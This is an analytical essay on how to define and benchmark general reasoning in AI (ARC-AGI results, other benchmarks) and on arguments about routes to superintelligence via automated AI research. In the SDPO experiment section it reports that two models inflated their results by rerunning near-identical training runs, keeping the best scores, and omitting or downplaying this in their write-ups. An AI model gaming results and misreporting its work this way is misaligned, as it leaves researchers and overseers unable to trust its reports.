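General reasoning usually means solving unfamiliar problems of many kinds without training on each. This definition leaves open how unfamiliar the problems must be and how much earlier learning to allow, and the answers affect how much a higher benchmark score shows about general reasoning. A general factor cannot settle what general reasoning is, because it summarises whichever tests researchers happened to include.

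### Success in every computable environment

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Their measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi ,$$

where $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about a thousandth of that.

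Nobody can compute this number, because there are infinitely many environments and no general way to find $K$. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those run for a very long time before they produce anything and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell them apart. The weights also depend on the programming language, so switching languages can change which of two agents scores higher.

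### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In a simplified form of the definition, a system earns the following for each task it masters, averaged over a range of tasks:

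$$\frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

The difficulty is higher when the test differs more from anything the system has met before.

Suppose two learners both reach 90 percent accuracy at identifying mushrooms. Each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but the first needs 990 units of experience and the second needs 40. If the score is accuracy divided by the total of knowledge and experience, the second learner scores 20 times as high. If its designer had secretly built in a field guide worth another 950 units, both totals would be 1,000 and the scores would be equal. A ranking by accuracy alone would show a tie in both cases.

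Chollet's full formula measures these quantities by program length, so it has the same problem as Legg and Hutter's. A practical test has to control prior knowledge and experience through its design.

### Speed of adaptation, with humans as specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that even people are not generally intelligent. Many consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest chess player of all time, yet ordinary computer programs play far better. People call him good at chess because they compare him with other people. On this view, evolution made humans very quick to learn the kinds of tasks that mattered for survival, and people don't notice how much lies outside that range. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time,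 memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

Another proposed goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. Progress is measured by how fast a system acquires new skills. The proposal leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful.

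Goldfeder and colleagues argue against truly general definitions by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. But that average gives every problem equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, and with those weights some agents do beat others. Goldfeder and colleagues also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in so many environments, but a scale can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

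A system that has already seen thousands of mushrooms will learn a mushroom test quickly, so measuring speed alone would make it look adaptable even if it isn't. Chollet's definition avoids this problem.

### Ten more points on ImageNet

Suppose an image classifier improves from 75 to 85 percent accuracy on ImageNet. In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, naming the 50,000 validation photographs is one environment among infinitely many, and each bit in the shortest program that produces an environment halves its weight. A program that shows those particular photographs has to contain them in some form, and they take up several gigabytes, so the weight is roughly one half multiplied by itself billions of times. Unless the improvement also helps in other environments, it adds practically nothing to the classifier's score.

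By Chollet's definition, the value of the gain depends on how the developers achieved it. If they used ten times as many labelled photographs, efficiency may well have fallen. If they used the same 1.28 million photographs and no extra built-in knowledge, they have found a more efficient way to learn one task. That task is fairly easy, since the test images closely resemble the training images. Even then, the improvement is in the training method, because the finished network has fixed weights and learns nothing new.

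Goldfeder and colleagues would ask how long a system tested on ImageNet needs to learn its next task, such as reading X-rays. Its ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure how quickly it learns new tasks.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI with the 2019 definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule is to delete everything except the largest shape and colour it red. The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist or that one thing can be inside another, which limits the advantage of prior knowledge. The small number of examples limits experience. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains that official scoring uses private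 puzzles so that developers cannot train on the answers.

The second version, from March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle and at least two solved it. So the often-quoted human score of 100 percent means that every puzzle is solvable, not that a typical person solves them all.

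The third version, from March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could play both using at most half the code that two separate programs would need.

The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median number taken by people who completed that level. Reasoning between actions is not counted. A score of 100 percent means matching this human baseline on every level, which is a higher standard than average human play because the baseline leaves out people who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the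 public games.

### Results, dates and costs

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20 percent with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, GPT-4o scored only 5 percent. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation.

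ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for less than two years. The winning contest entry in 2025 scored 24 percent, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 91.25 percent for the 2026 winner.

The best models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. ARC Prize's *Results* page and Faisal's article give these later scores:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, highest official score |
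|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize also tests models with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the older history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, scored 62.7 percent for $26,098 in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent for $18,817 with the adapter. When Astra's reasoning effort was reduced to medium in the standard set-up, its score fell to 38.6 percent and the cost rose to $48,090, probably because it took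 more moves to make progress.

The human testers earned about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so $18,817 would have paid for almost 1,500 attempts. Astra is more efficient than people in actions but apparently not in money, and the official score counts only actions.

### Ability or preparation

Practice on similar puzzles may account for much of the high scores on the first two versions. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated over millions of puzzles, this covers the possible rules so densely that a private puzzle is no longer very new. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that something like this happened, deliberately or not, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers ARC uses for them, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This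 shows that the model was trained on ARC data, but not how much this raised its score.

A small model provides better evidence that practice can greatly improve a score. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, only slightly larger than AlexNet, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A model that small can hardly have broad reasoning ability, yet its score would have looked remarkable a year earlier.

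A low score can also understate a model's ability. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves as the history grew. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

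Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further without changing any weights. Their software had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against earlier moves, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 99 percent, with the stronger Fable 5 replaying the games on which Opus had done badly. Keeping the better of two results inflates the score somewhat, and the team could refine its method on these public games, but neither factor explains a rise from near zero.

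These results suggest that models could already work out unfamiliar rules if they had a reliable record of what they had tried. They also show that the score measures a model together with its software. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reaches the same conclusion from a contest entry that ran an open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and Frieder attributes the score to many such choices rather than any one of them.

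GPT-6 Astra's play on private games is the strongest evidence for the ability the games are meant to test. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were and the order in which to change them. Chollet and colleagues had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

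OpenAI had a little over five months between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's test, so it may have trained Astra on similar games. Chollet's definition would count that training as experience, but the official score excludes it because counting starts at the first move of the test. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how efficiently a model learns a new game after whatever training it has had. If training taught a model to work out the rules of games it had never seen, the model has that ability, at least for games of this type.

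Astra's ability to find rules may not extend much beyond ARC Prize's games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-time critic of language models, calls Astra impressive but says the key unknown is how robust its rule-finding is. He expects it to have trouble with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize does not call Astra generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The next version of its test, planned for early 2027, will examine whether models can come up with new ideas.

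### Whether any benchmark can be general

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji and colleagues argue that no finite benchmark can represent general ability. The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms hold rather arbitrary collections, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

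Raji and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE represent general ability, because there is no list of everything it includes. Someone chose the tasks, often because data were available, and the data come from particular places and reflect particular purposes. Calling benchmark scores a measure of general progress hides these choices. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for specific, well-described tasks and use other methods alongside them, such as studying the errors a system makes.

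A finite set of questions can be used to estimate performance on questions outside the set if both come from the same source. For example, a model's accuracy on fifty thousand photographs can be used to estimate its accuracy on millions more. For general reasoning, no one has defined a suitable population of tasks to sample from. Legg and Hutter defined one, but short computer programs dominate it, and few of those resemble anything people want done.

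### Many benchmarks together

One reply is to use varied tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that researchers have many benchmarks for mathematical reasoning, so the faults of each should largely cancel out. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for.

Averaging benchmark scores reduces only the errors that the benchmarks don't share. Suppose each score has a typical error of 10 points from causes specific to that benchmark and 3 points from a cause common to all of them, such as the use of exam questions. Averaging 25 benchmarks reduces the first error to 2 points and leaves the second at 3. The strong correlations behind the general factor don't rule out a shared error, since a shared error also produces correlations.

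Kearns tries to separate abilities from other influences on benchmark scores. Factor models allow for measurement error but ignore model size, so the strongest factor they find mostly reflects the number of weights. Scaling-law models, which relate performance to size, ignore measurement error and so fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size affects abilities, and abilities determine scores with some error.

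The combined model fitted data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, better than a factor model did, even after allowing for its complexity. It no longer had one dominant factor, and it predicted scores on held-out tasks better than the scaling-law model did. The better predictions suggest that the estimated abilities are more than quirks of the chosen tests, but calling any of them "reasoning" would require evidence of how the models solve the problems. A general factor that is linked to model size can still reflect general ability, just as a vocabulary test still measures vocabulary even though children's vocabulary grows with age.

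### New tests and learning from practice

Researchers can also write tests after a model's training has ended, so that the answers cannot be in its training data. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the game is a sequel, and the model could have read a lot about the original. New questions rule out memorised answers, but the model may still have practised on the same kind of question. The *ARC-AGI-3* report therefore advises designers to make private tests differ systematically from anything public.

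A third approach measures whether a model improves with practice during the test. In Epoch AI's EBR-bench, models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, taking notes as they play. Epoch AI chose the game because it is fairly obscure and uses mostly cards, so poor spatial reasoning matters little. Preparation could raise a model's score in the first game, but would not by itself make later scores higher than the first. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported that models did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans.

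This seems to conflict with the results on ARC-AGI-3, where models learned new games quickly. But the models in the July report were older than GPT-6, and the two tasks differ. An ARC-AGI-3 game responds to the same action in the same way every time, so a player can confirm or refute a rule with one move. In a game with shuffled cards, a player may lose after good decisions, which makes it much harder to tell what to change.

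In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. Discovering the card's value may have taken some learning. But a perfect score leaves no room to improve, so those attempts provide little evidence of whether Astra learns from practice.

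## What narrow progress implies about the route to superintelligence

A model that learned every unfamiliar game quickly would still fall well short of superintelligence, which covers virtually all cognitive tasks. People who expect narrow progress to lead to superintelligence usually have one of three routes in mind: the methods that win narrow contests may turn out to be general, enough narrow skills may add up to generality, or one narrow skill, AI research, may produce the others. An older argument holds that it is a mistake to infer progress toward superintelligence from narrow progress at all.

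### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised predictions about AI from the 1960s onwards. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus attacked the belief that any improvement in a program, however small, is progress towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. The argument runs:

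1. A gain is a step towards a goal only if later work can build on it to get there.
2. A program can improve at a narrow task by means that are useless for anything else.
3. A better score on a narrow task is therefore not, by itself, evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is the standard example of narrow progress. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules that its engineers had tuned with the help of chess masters. Those rules were no use for understanding a news story, though people hailed the computer as the start of an AI revolution. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four common fallacies, the first of which is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She identifies common sense as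 the recurring obstacle.

The argument is sound, but it isn't a way to tell which gains are dead ends. Even the monkey is a less clear case than it looks, because climbing trees probably helped give primates the grasping hands that people later used to build rockets. Mitchell's examples include the claim that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, and similar claims about Deep Blue and Watson, IBM's quiz-show winner. Developers have since extended GPT-3's training method to models that prove open conjectures and work out the rules of new games, while little of Deep Blue or Watson survives in current systems. In 2021 all three looked like impressive performances at limited tasks, and nobody could have told from their scores that GPT-3's method would lead further.

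### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed a way to tell them apart in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers on chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computing power later overtook these programs. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning. If computing keeps getting cheaper, and the methods that benefit most from it are not specific to any task, then a long contest on a narrow task will tend to select methods that work on other tasks too.

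Some of the methods that succeeded in the ImageNet contest were later used in language models. AlexNet replaced hand-designed measurements with learned ones and was trained on two graphics cards. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and its successors. They trained it with dropout, which AlexNet had used, and label smoothing, which came from a Google image classifier. The transformer also used the shortcut connections between layers that had made ResNet's depth possible. Salaudeen and Hardt's ImageNot results also suggest that the contest selected methods useful beyond ImageNet, because the architectures kept their order on a different dataset.

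The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in 2019 that people had put plenty of their own knowledge into these systems. A convolutional network can recognise a pattern anywhere in a picture because its designers built it to do so, and designers also chose the data. A more serious difficulty is that a method can work in many fields without producing a model that has broad abilities. Language models get their breadth from text, and another key part of the transformer, attention, came from work on translation. The bitter lesson is therefore a reason to expect methods to spread from one field to another, but it does not show when anyone will find the data and the task that turn a method into a broadly able model.

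Sutton's lesson also applies only where performance can be scored. A contest can select methods only if its organisers can tell which entry did better, and each of his examples has a winner or an error rate.

### A service for every task

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that no single system has to be general. His argument can be put as follows:

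1. Developers can build an AI service for any task whose results they can specify and judge.
2. AI will do more and more of the development, so new services will become cheap.
3. Services that together cover virtually every task, each better than the best humans, amount to superintelligence, even if none of them can do another's job.

Some developers now pursue a related idea, but instead of many services they build one model and train it on as many tasks as they can. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes how Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning, has one engineer spend about a week on each task, which is meant to fix one failure observed in a leading model.

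The labour is less of an obstacle than it sounds. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, contains roughly 19,000 task descriptions. If each task needed one fix that took an engineer a week, 400 engineers could cover them all in a year. If each needed a hundred fixes, finishing in a year would take 40,000 engineers, about as many as a large technology company employs.

Reed's more serious objection is that for most tasks the practice data do not exist, so a more efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. Programmers work in text, and the internet has a huge amount of what they produce. For closing an investment deal or negotiating with an armed group, it has mostly commentary. Reed compares training a model on such writing to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games.

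Even a few gaps in what services cover can affect most projects, because real projects combine many skills. If services cover 95 percent of skills and a project needs 20 skills, chosen independently, the chance that all 20 are covered is only 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. Drexler would answer that another service builds the missing ones. But that service must cope with tasks nobody prepared it for, so the need for generality shifts to the service that builds the others.

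### AI research as the skill that produces the others

If AI could do the developer's job, one narrow skill might be enough:

1. AI research consists largely of work that models are becoming good at.
2. When AI can match the best researchers, companies can run many copies of it, which will greatly speed up research.
3. Faster research will produce systems that are better at nearly everything, not only at AI research.
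4. Automating AI research will therefore lead quickly to superintelligence.

According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the first premise assumes that AI research consists substantially of tasks such as optimising software and designing experiments, that much of this work reduces to software engineering, and that models are highly competent at software engineering.

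Progress in software has been fast enough to make this plausible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives this length as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. That is a 1,440-fold increase, or a doubling every four or five months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

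AI research requires many different skills, however. Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in an AI company's research, grouped them into six categories, and rated how far current AI automates each task. The unautomated tasks limit the gain from automating the others. If AI did half the work ten times faster and could not speed up the rest, a project would take 0.5 + 0.05 of its former time, so research would go 1.8 times as fast. Doing that half instantly would only raise the figure to 2. If AI did 90 percent of the work ten times faster, research would go 5.3 times as fast, so most of the acceleration comes late, when few tasks are left for people.

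Waiting for experiments is one of the tasks that AI may struggle to speed up. Second Thoughts' GPT-4-era essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that training a leading model takes a lot of hardware and time, however clever the researcher is. A better researcher can learn more from each experiment, but the essay leaves open whether that would make AI three times or a thousand times as productive as people.

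### Agents at work in the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the results:

| Task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
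| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | not given | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, which could greatly affect the measured success rate. Suppose agents finish 60 percent of routine tasks and 20 percent of difficult ones. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, the agents finish 40 percent. If researchers learn to assign three routine tasks for every difficult one, the agents finish 50 percent without having improved. The bias can also lower the rate, because people who trust the agents more may give them harder work. The gap between 79 and 25 percent is more informative than the trend. Code for running models can be tested, so a checkable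 result does not by itself make a task easy for an agent.

Success on separate tasks does not necessarily speed up overall progress. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. They calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, with 1.2 and 2.4 corresponding to the ends of METR's range. One would expect a figure of 1.7 whether agents had nearly finished taking over half the work or were partway through taking over all of it, so it doesn't show how close the company is to full automation.

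### Attempts at whole research projects

Epoch AI tested whether models could carry out a project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training technique better than Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a strong recent method in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

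On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after equal training time and left out gains that did not come from the method itself, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol could look up. Fable 5's technique achieved effectively none of SDPO's gain (2 percent), according to the full report by Owen (2026).

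Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good scores. If a useless method's score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

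Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one. However, the test covers only one technique, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to invent something as good, and the result does not show how many.

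A harder test makes the agent decide what counts as an answer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors judged the result. The agents did all the engineering without help in six days, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

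Epoch AI also gave models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent against the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put Fable 5.2 at 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. No model fully met the standard on any task. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

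Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real jobs. Benchmark designers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

### From proofs to work that nobody can check

Mathematics shows how far AI can go when answers are easy to check. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof. OpenAI's models have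 also disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research will go the same way as mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that models prove theorems but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. A long list of working training recipes would be worth a great deal to an AI company, which mainly wants to know whether a recipe works.

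Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers knew about attention before 2017, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. In mathematics, models are best at searching persistently and connecting known ideas.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking results. A proof checker gives a definite answer using very little compute, while a training experiment uses a lot and its result depends partly on chance. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 ideas and 10 of them are good. A perfect check would identify those 10. An experiment that passes 80 percent of good ideas and 5 percent of useless ones would pass 8 good ideas and about 50 useless ones, so only 14 percent of the ideas that passed would be good. Running a second, independent experiment on everything that passed would raise the share to 72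 percent. Noisy checks can therefore still support discovery, provided someone runs the repeats and reports all of them, which neither Sol nor Fable 5 did.

Sol is a direct test of Patel's comparison because it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture in mathematics. Its 15 percent on the SDPO task suggests that success with proofs doesn't automatically carry over to other research, even when the results can be measured. But by October Sol was no longer among the best models, and later models did better, though they had the advantage of knowing the method. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the present lag than about whether it will last.

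In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the same progress. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily verified answers and performance on open-ended ones, and note that most tests of automated AI research use the first kind. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change too slowly for society to transform as fast. Epoch AI, whose analysis partly supports this view, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning can use automatic checks. It warned that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

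The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can widen even as performance on both improves. If success on checkable tasks rose from 40 to 90 percent while success on open-ended tasks rose from 10 to 40, the gap would grow from 30 points to 50, but success on open-ended tasks would have quadrupled. Kapoor and colleagues' observation is therefore evidence against AI taking over all research soon, but not against steady progress towards that point. Patel himself distinguishes the two kinds of work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because it lacks basic abilities to learn.

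### Self-improvement against benchmarks

Even if AI succeeded completely at AI research, better AI research would still have to lead to improvement in everything else. Reed argues that it would not. A company whose AI improves itself inside a data centre has to judge each new version by tests. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so Reed expects an isolated AI to get ever higher test scores while its abilities outside the laboratory lag behind. He cites SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, where human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept.

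Suppose each proposed change to a model has some effect on its real ability and a separate effect specific to the tests. The two effects vary independently around zero, and the test-specific one has three times the variance. If the company keeps the changes with the largest measured gains, on average only a quarter of the measured gain will be real, so a gain of 40 points would reflect an average rise in ability of 10.

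That calculation also suggests a reply to Reed. Ten points is less than 40, but ability did rise, and an automated laboratory might complete many more rounds of improvement than people would. Real gains stop only if the tests have nothing in common with the abilities that matter. A company can also replace its tests, and it does not have to work in isolation, since customers already give models many kinds of real tasks. Reed accepts that deployment would provide the missing information, but he objects to the idea that superintelligence could emerge from a closed data centre before anyone in the rest of the economy noticed.

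Another reply is that AI needs the ability to learn on the job more than it needs data about every job. A new manager has no records of decisions nobody has made yet, and learns from results. Reed answers that researchers need a varied set of real problems to develop and compare learning methods. Some of the information needed does not exist in advance, because buyers and voters reveal what they want only when they have to choose.

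Results since Reed wrote in May 2026 weaken the claim that models become good only at what they practise. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and training on mathematics alone has improved other models at science and programming. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty. But games give immediate feedback and a score, whereas a drug trial takes years and a bad merger may take as long to show its effects. Faster research inside a laboratory does not shorten those delays, so Reed's argument holds up best for abilities that people learn from slow and expensive feedback.

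### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree mainly about how long it will take to get from today's agents to fully automated research, and how much would follow from such automation. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has changed its forecasts quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers combined from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found little reason to change their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

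By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define such a researcher roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers only one company and has a wide range. Patel describes it as an estimate of progress on well-scoped tasks. If so, the estimate leaves out the open-ended work that is hardest for agents.

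Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study that divided ImageNet's gains between algorithms, compute and data, expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo does. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, that an intelligence explosion (rapid self-reinforcing progress) will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that the difference between 20 and 50 percent changes little about how urgently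 governments should prepare.

### Predictions that separate the views

All these views allow for higher benchmark scores next year, so higher scores alone will not decide between them. They differ about what else should happen:

| View | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| First-step fallacy | A method that excels at one task hits an obstacle, such as common sense, that more of the same work does not remove | The same method keeps working as tasks become broader |
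| Bitter lesson | General methods with more computing replace specialised designs in field after field | Hand-built systems keep their lead as computing gets cheaper |
| AI services | Coverage grows task by task, and systems built for other tasks do little for the gaps | Large gains on tasks that nobody prepared a system for |
| Automated AI research | Progress speeds up across most fields soon after AI takes over research | Research is automated, but other fields improve at their old pace |
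| Improvement against benchmarks | Test scores speed up after automation, while results in real jobs follow only as fast as deployment supplies data | A model developed without such data does equally well in new jobs |

The last two rows cannot be tested until AI does most AI research. Before then, a useful sign would be a model that invents a training method as good as SDPO without having seen one, and reports all its runs. If Patel is right, that is likely to happen soon. If models kept solving famous problems in mathematics for several more years but still could not invent such a method, his comparison between the two fields would be doubtful.

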